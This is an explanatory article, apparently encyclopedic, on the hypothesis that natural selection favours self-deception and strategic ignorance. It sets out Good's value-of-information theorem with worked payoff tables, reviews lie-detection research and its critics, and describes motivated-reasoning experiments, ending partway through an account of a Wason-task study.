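# Evolved Self-Deception and Strategic Ignorance

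## Why a mind might gain by not knowing

Evolved self-deception is the hypothesis that natural selection can favour minds that fail to learn or think through certain truths, because not knowing helps them to persuade, deceive or appear confident. Self-deception here includes any way of handling information that favours welcome conclusions over unwelcome ones in line with a person's goals. Strategic ignorance, a related idea, means not finding something out, or not thinking it through, because not knowing is an advantage.

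The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, already known for his papers on reciprocal altruism, parental investment and conflict between parents and offspring, introduced the hypothesis in 1976 in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He wrote that the conventional view, that selection steadily makes nervous systems picture the world more accurately, "must be a very naive view of mental evolution" (quoted in Time's *Why You Do What You Do*). In 2011, he and the social psychologist William von Hippel wrote a long article on the psychology of self-deception and the evidence for it.

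Trivers denied only that greater accuracy is always an advantage. It often is, and selection has undoubtedly sharpened eyesight, since a monkey that misjudges the distance to a branch falls. His exception concerned dealings with others. He argued that a cheat who believes his own story shows fewer signs of lying, and so is better able to deceive listeners who have themselves evolved to catch liars. Time magazine paired this with a similar claim by the zoologist Richard Alexander, who thought that selection had probably worked against people's awareness of their own selfish motives. Both claims go against a presumption that decision theorists can support with a proof.

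### The case for always looking

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less, even if a person has calculated both correctly. The statistician I. J. Good answered ten years later in a three-page note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out his argument step by step. Good considered a person who must choose among several acts and can first make an observation without lowering the payoff of any act. Her expected payoff from an act is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by the probabilities she assigns to them. Good proved that looking before choosing never gives her a lower expected payoff than choosing at once. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note of the 1920s, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and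 L. J. Savage proved the result independently in 1954.

Suppose an investor can enter a venture that pays +10 or −10 with equal chance, or abstain and receive 0. Without further information, both options are worth 0 on average. Now suppose she has a free test that gives the right verdict 80 per cent of the time. Half the time the verdict is favourable. The venture then has a 0.8 chance of winning 10 and a 0.2 chance of losing 10, which averages +6, so she enters. The other half of the time the verdict is unfavourable and the venture averages −6, so she abstains. The free test therefore raises her expected payoff from 0 to 3, which is half of 6 plus half of 0.

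The table shows where the gain comes from. Each cell is an act's payoff under one verdict, multiplied by the probability of that verdict.

| | Favourable verdict | Unfavourable verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each verdict | +3 | 0 | 3 |

An investor who skips the test must choose one row for both columns, while an investor who takes it can choose the better cell in each column. If f(j,k) is the contribution of act j under result k, Good's theorem follows from the fact that a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums: Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k). In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare a government that must impose one tax regime on the whole United States with one that can choose the best regime for each state.

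If the same act is best whatever the result, the two totals are equal and the observation is worth nothing. If success in the example paid 50 instead of 10, the investor would go ahead even after an unfavourable result, since a 0.2 chance of winning 50 outweighs a 0.8 chance of losing 10. The venture would be worth 20 with or without the test. The guarantee also applies only to averages. In the original example, the test leads her into a losing venture one time in ten, and away from a winning one just as often.

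### What has to fail

The theorem applies to a lone decision-maker under rather favourable conditions. Three of these matter most for Trivers's hypothesis: nobody reacts to what she knows, her later self will choose as she now wishes, and knowing is not itself painful.

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the observation must not change the world or the available acts. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. When other people are involved, the change usually comes from their response. Partners who see that the investor has tested the venture may demand the result or read it in her face. If their response costs her more than 3 on average, she does better without the test. Trivers's cheat faces the same problem because his listeners respond to signs of what he knows. So does a player in a bargaining game where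 the visibly uninformed side gets better terms.

The proof also assumes that the person will draw the right lesson from the result and then pick the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right lesson and then picks the worst act, but a much smaller fault is enough to make ignorance the better choice. Suppose the investor in the venture that pays +50 or −10 knows that she will soon turn timid and count every loss double. Without a verdict, or after a favourable one, she will still go ahead. After an unfavourable one, she will weigh a 0.2 chance of 50 against a 0.8 chance of what then feels like −20, and will pull out, although by her present standards she should stay in. Her expected payoff is therefore 19 if she tests and 20 if she does not.

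Good's theorem applies only to information that is free of every cost, including the distress of knowing. In the first example, bad news arrives half the time. If the investor would pay more than 6 to avoid the distress it causes, the average cost exceeds 3 and the test is no longer worth taking.

Bayesians have a stock reply to such cases, which the philosopher Gregory Wheeler reports as lore. They say the supposed exceptions merely hide a disadvantage of learning, and the usual calculation applies once that disadvantage is included. This seems right as a way to calculate the value of learning, at least when the disadvantage is distress or other people's reactions. But it does little to support the view that Trivers attacked, since accuracy still harms the animal in these cases.

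Ahmed and Salow describe another kind of exception, one involving no onlookers, weakness of will or distress. In their example, a clock has a single hand and sixty unmarked positions, and a glance places the hand only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those three are even, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, when it is odd. The same error occurs wherever the hand points. Offered a bet on either answer that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, she would buy the losing one every time, and she can work this out before she looks. Critics object that people can always tell what their evidence is, or that a glance would favour the middle position. Ahmed and Salow defend the case but claim only that their description of it is not obviously wrong. If they are right, a sense that misleads in a predictable way can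 be worse than none, though Trivers's hypothesis does not depend on such unusual cases.

People sometimes turn down free information. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews the evidence from economics and psychology and divides the reasons into two kinds. Reasons are strategic when ignorance brings a practical advantage, such as committing a person to a course of action, and hedonic when the belief itself is unpleasant to hold. Standard economics has always allowed for strategic reasons, but the review's medical examples point mostly to hedonic ones. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid a test result for herpes simplex virus 1, and 16 per cent did so for virus 2, which most of them thought more serious. Survey evidence is harder to interpret. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18 per cent of those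 who had taken a test never returned for the result, but only 23 per cent of that group said fear had kept them away.

### Thinking as a way of finding out

Critics could object that Good had justified only the gathering of new evidence, when Ayer's puzzle was about why people should use the evidence they already have. According to Torsell, Good answered that a person's stored evidence is like a written record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. Skyrms extends Good's theorem to cases with no observation, in which someone thinks about a subject and may or may not come up with something.

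An ideal reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows, so there would be nothing to extend. A mind with limited computation has not. Suppose that the investor already has the venture's accounts, and that some arithmetic on them would yield the same 80-per-cent verdict as the test. The accounts determine the answer, but until she does the arithmetic she is unsure of it, can put probabilities on the possible answers, and would act differently on one than on the other. Good's proof requires only these conditions. If the arithmetic costs her nothing, it is worth 3 to her, just as the test was.

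Skyrms requires that the person regard her coming thought as learning. Roughly, this means that, supposing thinking will leave her 80 per cent confident of something, she now gives it a probability of 80 per cent. Her present confidence therefore equals the average of the levels she expects to end up with. The investor satisfies this, since half of 0.8 plus half of 0.2 is the 0.5 she started from. Someone who expects to talk herself into a comfortable falsehood does not, so the theorem does not assure her that further thought will help.

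If thinking resembles looking, it can do harm in the same circumstances. Others may react to a conclusion a person has reached, her later self may misuse it, or it may hurt. A person or a species can then gain from withheld deliberation, which means not drawing a conclusion within reach of what one already knows, for a reason other than saving effort. Golman and colleagues count this among the ways of avoiding information. They cite an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which negotiators read the materials of a legal case and were paid for accurately predicting the judge's ruling. Those who learned which side they would represent before reading were far more biased than those who learned it afterwards, and more often ended in a costly deadlock. Both groups had the same materials, so the bias came from how they read and weighed them.

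The phrase "other than saving effort" matters because most unfinished thinking has an innocent explanation. If the arithmetic takes an hour that the investor values at 4, and the answer is worth only 3, she is right to leave the accounts in the drawer. Economists call this rational inattention. Golman and colleagues exclude it from active avoidance, which requires that the person knows the information is available and would decline it even if it were free. This is hard to check outside the laboratory. Golman and colleagues note that people may even cite the price of a medical test, to others or to themselves, to hide a different motive. The herpes experiment is stronger evidence than most because avoiding the result cost money, so anyone trying to save money would have chosen to find out.

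### Whose payoff counts

Good's theorem scores every act by the chooser's own preferences. An account of how minds evolved needs a different score, the selection criterion, which is whatever determines which ways of thinking persist. In evolution, that is reproductive success. People use what they know to get many other things they want, such as safety, comfort and a long life.

The timid investor's numbers can illustrate the consequence. Suppose +50 and −10 are now the effects of a risky bid for status on a person's number of descendants, in arbitrary units, and the person minds an injury twice as much as its effect on descendants would warrant.

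| | Does not look, goes ahead | Looks, then chooses by own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Value by the selection criterion | 20 | 19 |
| Value by the person's own goals | 15 | 18 |

Ignorance scores 1 higher by the selection criterion but 3 lower by the person's own goals. An inherited reluctance to think about the odds could spread in such conditions while leaving the people who carry it worse off. The figures are invented and show only that the two standards can favor different choices. A general aversion to evidence would do badly in all the everyday cases where Good's theorem holds, so such a habit would probably have to be selective to spread.

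The same distinction complicates the division between strategic and hedonic reasons. Distress affects reproductive success only through what it makes people do. Someone who refuses a medical test out of dread has a hedonic reason, but the dread may be an inherited trait that persisted because not knowing gave her ancestors some advantage in dealing with other people. It may equally be a side effect of caring about one's health. Refusal rates cannot show which explanation is correct.

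When biologists call such habits "strategic" or "deliberate", they are describing the design and need not mean that anyone made a conscious choice. A moth whose wings match the bark has a strategy of concealment without having planned it. The evolutionary hypothesis therefore covers more cases than Golman and colleagues' definition, which includes only people who know that there is something to find out. An evolved habit might work by keeping the question from occurring to a person. That would make it harder to study, because an experimenter would not see anyone refuse information. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether some part of such a mind must still register the truth.

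## Believing a lie in order to hide it

Good's theorem does not hold when other people react to what a person knows, and a liar has more reason than most to fear such reactions. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) develops Trivers's earlier idea that a cheat who believes his own story is harder to catch. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with comments from other researchers, some of whom doubted that liars give themselves away often enough for the argument to work.

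### How knowledge gives a liar away

A man selling a car with a failing gearbox gets a better price, at the buyer's expense, if she believes him when he says the gearbox is sound. Because deceivers gain and the people they deceive lose, natural selection favours both the ability to deceive and the ability to spot deception. Better detection then favours better deceivers, in what biologists call an arms race. Listeners look for deception cues, which are signs in speech or behaviour that a speaker knows his claim is false. Von Hippel and Trivers propose that deceivers gained an advantage by no longer knowing that their claims were false. A seller who has persuaded himself that the gearbox is sound can make the same false claim without giving off any of these cues.

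They sort the cues into four kinds. Nervousness comes from thinking about the consequences of being caught. It is a poor guide, since honest people also become nervous under questioning, and a listener who relies on it will make false accusations. Suppression is the effort to hide nervousness, and it can produce its own signs. For example, a liar who tightly controls his face and limbs may speak in a higher pitch. Cognitive load is the mental work of telling one version of events while keeping the true one in mind, and it can lead to pauses, simpler sentences and fewer gestures. The fourth kind is personal quirks, such as rubbing an ear, which only people who know the liar well can learn to read.

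Von Hippel and Trivers propose two further benefits of believing one's own lie. People report that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, and brain-imaging studies have linked it to greater activity in regions involved in cognitive control. A seller who believes his own story can therefore give more attention to the bargaining. He may also face less retribution if the truth comes out, because he can honestly plead that he made a mistake. This second benefit depends on people treating honest error more leniently than deceit, which experiments on excuses have tested directly.

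### When a false belief is worth its cost

A false belief also does harm. The seller who trusts his gearbox may go on driving his own family around in the car until someone buys it. Let G be what he gains if the buyer accepts the lie, L what he loses if she catches it, and C the cost to him of acting on the false belief. The buyer catches him with probability k if he knows that he is lying, and with probability b if he believes what he says. His expected payoffs are:

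- as a knowing liar, (1 − k)G − kL
- as a believer, (1 − b)G − bL − C

Subtracting one from the other shows that belief pays when (k − b)(G + L) > C.

In an invented example, a seller gains 10 from a successful lie and loses 15 from a detected one. If buyers catch 40 per cent of sellers who lie knowingly, lying knowingly is worth 0.6 × 10 minus 0.4 × 15, which is 0. If they catch only 20 per cent of sellers who believe the lie, believing it is worth 0.8 × 10 minus 0.2 × 15, which is 5. Self-deception is then better if the seller loses less than 5 by acting on the false belief. If buyers catch only 22 per cent of knowing liars, lying knowingly is worth 4.5, and self-deception is better only if that loss is less than 0.5.

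The table also includes two cases in which people punish an honest mistake less severely, so a believer loses 10 instead of 15 when the truth comes out.

| | Knowing liars caught | Believers caught | Knowing liar's payoff | Believer's payoff before C | Largest C worth bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cues | 40% | 20% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Faint cues | 22% | 20% | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Faint cues, lighter punishment | 22% | 20% | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
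| No cues, lighter punishment | 20% | 20% | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The inequality depends on the difference between k and b, the part of detection that comes from the speaker's knowledge, so frequent detection alone does not favour self-deception. If every buyer took the car to a mechanic, sincere and insincere sellers would fail equally often, and believing the lie would bring the seller only the harm of a false belief.

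A bad liar can also keep quiet. If buyers caught 60 per cent of knowing liars, lying knowingly would be worth −5, so a sensible seller would say nothing about the gearbox and get 0. Believing the lie would still be worth at most 5 to him, even though the difference in detection rates had doubled.

The cost C covers more than bad decisions about the subject of the lie. In *It takes a thief to catch a thief*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2011) objects that people who are blind to their own deceit will probably understand less about deceit in others. If that makes the seller miss just one more in every twenty lies he is told, and each missed lie costs him 10, he loses 0.5 on average for every lie he hears. If he hears as many lies as he tells, this loss cancels the whole margin in the case of faint cues.

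### A contest between hunger and fear

The inequality represents the listener by a fixed probability, whereas an evolutionary game lets both sides respond. *Self-deception in an Evolutionary Game* (Byrne and Kurland, 2001) uses such a game to compare Trivers's claim with neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's opposing view that self-deception does more harm than good.

They started from the hawk–dove game, a standard model of animal conflict. Two animals want the same food, and each must choose to fight for it (hawk) or give way (dove). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the food is worth 10 and an injury counts as −30. Two hawks fight, each with an even chance of winning the food or being injured, so they average −10. Two doves average 5 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 10 and the dove gets 0. An animal that is sure its rival will fight does best to give way, so a convincing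 threat can win the food without a fight.

Byrne and Kurland gave their players a simple psychology, adapted from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a set of semi-independent parts. A "hunger" module assesses the benefits of competing and a "fear" module assesses the costs. When the two conflict, the player is ambivalent about fighting. Types of player differ in how they resolve the conflict. Some do it by self-deception, which can alter their beliefs before or after they signal. The players display to each other, revise their beliefs based on what they have seen, and then commit to playing hawk or dove. The self-deceiving types did better than the type that did not deceive itself.

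This answers Ramachandran's objection in principle, because self-deception need not do an animal more harm than good, even when the belief that shapes its display also affects its decision to fight. But the model assumes that players' signals influence their rivals' beliefs, and Byrne and Kurland examined how much their result depends on the strength of that influence. If rivals learned little from each other's displays, an animal would gain little by deceiving itself to improve its own. Later modelling has not settled the matter. For example, in *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) study how deception emerges under evolutionary pressure in games about contributing to a common good, but they do not address self-deception.

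### How well people detect lies

The usual estimate of how well people detect lies comes from a 2006 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. It covered 206 documents and 24,483 judges. *In their own words*, a paper on fraud victims, summarises the results: the judges told truths from lies correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and accepted 61 per cent of the truths.

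These figures allow a rough estimate of the difference between k and b. The liars in such experiments know that they are lying, often because the experimenter has told them to. A perfect self-deceiver would presumably look like someone telling the truth. Judges mistook truth-tellers for liars 39 per cent of the time, 8 percentage points below the 47 per cent rate at which they caught liars. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 15, lowering the risk of detection by 8 points would be worth 2 to anyone who already gained on average from knowing lies. Both rates are probably too high for ordinary conversation, since people do not usually listen to a neighbour to judge whether he is lying.

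An advantage of this size could still matter to natural selection, and it does not seem to be due to chance. The 54 per cent average comes from nearly 300 tests, and *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* reports that it is 0.41 standard deviations above chance, a difference extremely unlikely to be luck.

Von Hippel and Trivers think that people detect lies much better outside the laboratory than in it, and give four reasons. Most lies in experiments have trivial consequences, so the liar has little to be nervous about. Judges usually cannot question the liar, although asking for details would add to his mental load. They are also strangers to him and cannot know his quirks, whereas our ancestors lived among people they knew well. Finally, judges work alone, while people in a group can seek advice from any members who are much better at detecting lies.

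Two pieces of evidence support this view. Police officers who watched recordings of real interrogations, in which the suspects had much to lose, judged about 72 per cent of the statements correctly. In a 1996 diary study by DePaulo and colleagues, students and other volunteers wrote down the lies they told over a week and reported that 15 to 23 per cent had been detected.

Although the psychologist Aldert Vrij had carried out the research on police officers with Samantha Mann, he was not persuaded. In *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), he objected that the available literature contradicts the claim that people are good at detecting lies, and that von Hippel and Trivers's reasons for setting that literature aside are unconvincing.

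Most of those reasons do look weak against the evidence. High stakes frighten truthful suspects as well as guilty ones. The officers could also hear what the suspects said, so their success may not have come from watching for nervousness. Questioning a speaker often makes listeners think he is more honest, whether or not he is lying, which communication researchers call the probing effect. The supposed experts are hard to find. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, covered 12,704 judges and found almost no consistent difference in ability between them. Its measure of consistency was 0.13, on a scale where 1 would mean that the same people always did best.

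The point about strangers is harder to dismiss. Von Hippel and Trivers cite a study that followed pairs of same-sex friends as evidence that people learn to detect each other's lies as they grow closer. Pooled results that come mainly from strangers cannot rule this out.

The diary study's detection rate of about one lie in five may be an underestimate, since liars do not always learn that they have been caught. The diaries give no comparable rate for self-deceivers, because nobody records a statement he believes as a lie. The rate also does not show what gave the liars away. In *How People Really Detect Lies*, Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students to recall a lie that they had uncovered. Most had learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and very few had relied only on how the speaker behaved at the time.

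Vrij also objected that people who believe their own stories are not lying. He is right in the ordinary sense of the word, since a liar must think that what he says is false. But the proposal can be restated without the word. The seller's interest in a good price leads him to a false belief, which then misleads the buyer into paying too much, and her overpayment is what matters for selection.

The psychologist David Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, thought the central claim plausible but contrary to many psychological findings, and asked for direct experiments. He also suggested a rival explanation, that people deceive best when they do not care about the truth. A seller who has never thought about the gearbox does not have to control a fear of being caught or keep a second version of the story in mind. Because he holds no false belief about the gearbox, he may also notice that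 the gears have started to slip sooner than a seller who believes it is sound. If indifference hides a deceiver as well as false belief does, and does him less harm, selection should favour it.

Von Hippel and Trivers replied to their critics in the same issue with *Reflections on Self-Deception*. They discussed how well people detect deception and whether self-deceivers are lying, and concluded that none of the criticisms called for a major change to the theory. Their case against the laboratory figures could still be right, at least for lies between people who know each other well, but establishing it would take experiments on friends or relatives with something serious at stake.

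### Why liars are hard to catch

People could be bad at detecting lies either because they misread useful signs or because liars give very few. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, pooled earlier studies and concluded that the weakness of the signs was mainly responsible. The behaviour that makes listeners suspicious matches the behaviour that accompanies lying quite well, but liars behave only slightly differently from people telling the truth.

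Signs of lying are nearly absent, so even an ideal observer can learn little from them. This is a bigger problem for von Hippel and Trivers's theory than poor detection alone. If listeners had only been watching for the wrong signs, selection could have made them better at detecting lies, and liars would then have needed some protection.

Research on individual cues supports this. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible signs of deception. *Deceptively simple* explains that several of them, including vocal pitch and response length, predicted lying, but so weakly that they are almost useless for detecting it. Pitch varies a good deal even when people tell the truth, and people differ in how strongly they show each sign. A 2020 review, *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, concluded that researchers had still not found a reliable non-verbal cue. It also found no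 scientific support for the popular idea, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, that fleeting facial expressions reveal lies.

Defenders of the hypothesis could reply in two ways. The first is that signs of lying vary between people and so may not show up in averages. If one liar fidgets from nerves and another sits unnaturally still to hide them, a study of movement may find no difference between liars and truth-tellers. Someone who knows both men might still notice that each is lying. The argument would then still apply to lies told to family and friends, but not to lies told to strangers.

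The other reply is that liars seem hard to catch because selection has already made them so, as we would expect from an arms race. But the liars in these experiments knew the truth, so if selection made them hard to read, it did so without making them believe their lies. There would then be less need for self-deception to hide a lie.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher who co-wrote the survey on uncovered lies, has developed a broader explanation called truth-default theory. According to the theory, people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, which is sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time. A knowing liar therefore starts with a good chance of success, and people may never examine his manner. Levine also suggests that a few transparent liars account for much of judges' small success at detecting lies. The average difference of 8 points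 might then come mainly from a minority who leak badly, while most liars hardly leak at all. Believing their own lies could help that minority a good deal, although lying less might help them as much.

### What people think about their own lies

One complaint about older experiments was that nobody had much to gain by being believed. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) asked 100 students to record two 30-second videos each. In one, the student described a real story from the front page of the *New York Times*. For the other, the student saw a blank screen and could make up a story. Each video could earn the student $10 if a viewer believed it described a real news event. The 193 viewers, recruited online, each judged 20 videos and could earn $5 for a correct answer on one chosen at random.

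Viewers believed 56 per cent of the true videos and 52 per cent of the false ones. In a similar, earlier experiment that Gneezy and Serra-Garcia published in 2021, viewers rated true and false videos as equally truthful. The 4-point difference in the later study is again an estimate of what a speaker could gain by sounding perfectly sincere. With the gain of 10 and loss of 15 used earlier, it is worth 1. This estimate may be too high, because someone telling a true story can draw on real details, while someone who sincerely believes a false one cannot. On the other hand, $10 is a small sum compared with the price of a car or the loss of an ally, and the viewers were strangers who could not ask questions. The study therefore does not answer most of von Hippel and Trivers's complaints about laboratory experiments.

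The students expected a much larger difference. They predicted that viewers would believe 67 per cent of their true videos and 51 per cent of their false ones. On average, they were almost exactly right about the false videos but far too optimistic about the true ones. In a separate survey, 1,011 Americans considered imagined conversations, such as one in which a car seller tells a buyer that he has never carried a dog in the car. They also thought that the same words were more likely to be believed if they were true, by between 19 and 26 percentage points.

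This expectation affects whether people lie. In a third experiment, students chose whether to record a true video or a false one, and a successful lie paid twice as much as a successful truth. Only 33 per cent chose to lie. When they were paid the same amounts without having to persuade anyone, 81 per cent chose to lie. Many of the students who had to persuade someone apparently told the truth because they expected a lie to fail.

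People with this expectation have a motive to convince themselves before they try to convince others. At the same stakes, the 16-point difference the students expected would make sincerity worth 4, but the difference the viewers showed makes it worth only 1. Someone who deliberately worked himself into a belief on these grounds would give up too much for it. Natural selection depends on the actual difference, so people's belief that sincerity persuades is not evidence that it benefited their ancestors.

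### If demeanour reveals little

If the pessimists are right that a liar's manner gives away almost nothing, the inequality leaves little room for a harmful false belief, and perhaps none where people discover lies through facts. A seller who knows the gearbox is faulty can keep the test drive short and away from steep hills. One who has persuaded himself that it is sound has no reason to avoid the hills, and the buyer hears the gears slip. In such cases listeners catch believers more often than knowing liars, so self-deception makes deception less successful.

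The two corollaries hold up better, because neither depends on the buyer reading the seller's face. The last row of the table shows that lighter punishment is worth 1 even when listeners catch both kinds of speaker equally often, and any saving in mental effort is extra. But both benefits are uncertain. People will be lenient only if they accept that the mistake was honest, which may be difficult when it was so convenient, and a practised liar may find his story little more tiring than the truth.

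The argument is most plausible for beliefs that do little harm when they are wrong. A person who thinks he is more generous than he is may persuade others to trust him, and the error seldom puts him in danger. Others also can't easily check his motives, so they may give more weight to his sincerity than they would if he were selling a car they could inspect. If self-deception evolved mainly to hide lies, it should be common on subjects like these and rare where a false belief would soon hurt the person who held it.

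## How unwelcome truths are kept out of mind

A seller who would gain by believing his car's gearbox is sound still has to form that belief, and the evidence may point the other way. Von Hippel and Trivers describe several stages at which a person can block unwelcome information. The seller can bias his search by putting off a mechanic's check. If the gears grind on the way home, he can bias his attention by concentrating on the traffic, his interpretation by blaming the cold weather, or his memory by forgetting the noise before a buyer calls. Blocking information earlier leaves less of it in his mind, since he has no bad report to forget if he never has the car checked.

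### Stopping while the news is good

A person can bias a search without refusing to look, by stopping as soon as she likes what she sees. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested for this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the set-up. Participants who thought they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited.

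Ditto and Lopez had participants test themselves for an enzyme deficiency with a strip of ordinary yellow paper that never changed colour. They told some participants that the strip would turn green if their enzyme level was normal, and others that it would turn green if they had the deficiency. The unchanged strip was therefore bad news for the first group and good news for the second. Participants decided for themselves when the test was over, and those facing bad news waited about half a minute longer on average. Roughly half of them also tested themselves again, for instance by redipping the strip, compared with fewer than one in five of those facing good news.

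In another of the experiments, participants turned over cards to learn about a student. According to Gilbert's description in Decision Science News, those who liked him kept looking for something that would let them speak well of him, while those who disliked him turned over a few cards and gave up.

The saliva experiment shows that people treat good and bad news differently. But because it had no group with nothing at stake, it cannot show whether people with good news stopped sooner than usual or people with bad news went on longer. Some of the extra half-minute may also have been good judgement, since a healthy young adult has reason to think a dangerous deficiency unlikely, and it is sensible to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one.

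### What a stopping rule can do

A stopping rule is how someone decides when to stop gathering evidence or thinking. Suppose a person's situation is equally likely to be good or bad, and she can draw up to three signals, each right 70 per cent of the time. She stops as soon as good signals outnumber bad ones, or after the third signal. The table lists every way her search can end. The last column multiplies the chance of each ending by her confidence at that point.

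| Signals drawn | Chance of this ending | Her confidence that the state is good | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 70% | 35.0% |
| Bad, good, good | 10.5% | 70% | 7.4% |
| Bad, then one good and one bad | 21% | 30% | 6.3% |
| Bad, bad, bad | 18.5% | 7.3% | 1.4% |
| All endings | 100% | | 50% |

She ends up favouring the good state 60.5 per cent of the time. If she always drew three signals, she would favour it 50 per cent of the time, because she would treat good and bad signals alike. The extra 10.5 percentage points come from cases where her first signal is good and the next two would have been bad. In these cases she stops when her belief in the good state is 70 per cent, though drawing the other two signals would have lowered it to 30 per cent.

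Yet her average confidence is still 50 per cent, because stopping early also makes her miss some good news. When all three signals would have been good, a full search would have raised her confidence to 93 per cent, but she stops at 70. She often reaches the welcome view but holds it only moderately. When she reaches the unwelcome view, she holds it firmly, with an average confidence in the good state of about 19 per cent.

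The same balance holds at every step. After one good signal she is 70 per cent confident. A second good signal would raise her confidence to about 84 per cent, and a bad one would return it to 50. The chances of these outcomes are 58 and 42 per cent, so her expected confidence is 70 per cent whether she draws another signal or stops. No stopping rule can change this average as long as she reads each signal correctly and decides whether to stop only from what she has already seen.

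Comparing her with people who always draw the same number of signals shows what the rule does to accuracy.

| Rule | Average number of draws | Favours the good state | Favours the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always draw one | 1 | 50% | 70% |
| Stop when good signals lead | 2 | 60.5% | 74.2% |
| Always draw three | 3 | 50% | 78.4% |

The lopsided searcher does worse than a thorough one but better than one who always stops at the first signal. This is relevant to the gap in Ditto and Lopez's design. Extra checking of bad news and early acceptance of good news both bias verdicts toward the welcome conclusion, but a normally careless person who becomes careful only when the news is bad also becomes more accurate.

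The rule can also mislead other people more than it misleads her. A listener who hears only her verdict and assumes she drew all three signals will think a favourable verdict is 78 per cent likely to be right, when the true figure is 70 per cent. On average, such a listener ends up about 56 per cent confident that the state is good. She can therefore persuade others without believing anything her evidence does not support.

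To raise her own average confidence, she has to do something else to the evidence, such as weighing it unevenly or forgetting some of it. If she follows the same stopping rule but treats bad signals as right only 60 per cent of the time, her average confidence rises to 58 per cent. If she instead weighs every signal correctly but afterwards forgets one bad signal whenever she has had any, it rises to 57 per cent. Both methods also require that she fail to correct for the habit, because if she knew she tended to forget bad news, remembering none would do little to reassure her.

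### Handling evidence already in hand

Experiments have found biases of this kind at each later stage. In *The Gaze of the Optimist* (2005), Derek Isaacowitz tracked students' eye movements and found that the more optimistic ones looked less at pictures of skin cancer. This is a correlation, so looking away may contribute to optimism rather than result from it. In *See What You Want to See* (2006), Balcetis and Dunning tested interpretation by briefly showing participants a figure that could be read as the letter B or the number 13. One reading meant getting a glass of orange juice and the other an unpleasant drink. Participants mostly reported the reading that brought the juice.

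In *Motivated Recruitment of Autobiographical Memories*, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) led some students to believe that extraverts do better in life and others that introverts do. Students more readily recalled episodes in which they had shown the favoured trait. This could happen without students losing any memories, because it was enough for a few that fitted the trait to come to mind first.

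Such methods have limits. Kunda (1990) argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* that people who want a certain conclusion choose the ways of thinking most likely to produce it, but reach it only if they can justify it in a way that seems reasonable. Most people have been outgoing on some occasions and shy on others, so a student can find support for either description of himself, but he would find it much harder to justify believing that he had won a chess tournament if he never had.

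The need for a justification also explains why people often think harder about claims they dislike. *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception* (Lynch, 2017) describes a study by Liberman and Chaiken in which women read an article reporting that caffeine greatly increased the risk of a serious breast disease. Those who drank between two and seven cups of coffee a day came away more sceptical than those who drank none. They read the alarming passages more critically instead of simply skipping them.

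Edwards and Smith (1996) studied the same habit in arguments about social and political questions. They proposed that people take arguments for their existing views at face value and scrutinise arguments against them. Their participants spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with and thought of more objections to them. In such cases, people direct their thinking at unwelcome arguments as well as withholding it from welcome ones. A seller may spend an hour looking for faults in a mechanic's bad report after spending a minute on a good one. He is really thinking during that hour and may find real faults, but he would have found faults in the good report too if he had given it an hour.

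### A logic problem people solve when they dislike the rule

Raising objections takes knowledge as well as effort, so these studies cannot easily show that someone failed to draw a conclusion she could have reached. A puzzle with one right answer is better suited to showing this. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a well-known one in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About one person in five gets it right. Most people choose E but overlook the 7, often choosing the 4 instead, though nothing on its other side could break the rule.

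Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), predicted that people would look for the card that could refute a rule if they wanted the rule to be false. They expected people to ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. In their first experiment, 44 students filled in a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in "emotional lability" (strong, changeable emotions). The students then heard about a supposed study of monks and rabbis and had to test the hypothesis that everyone in it of one type, high or low, had died early. The researchers chose at random which type each student's hypothesis named. Four cards represented four of the men, and the students chose two to turn over.

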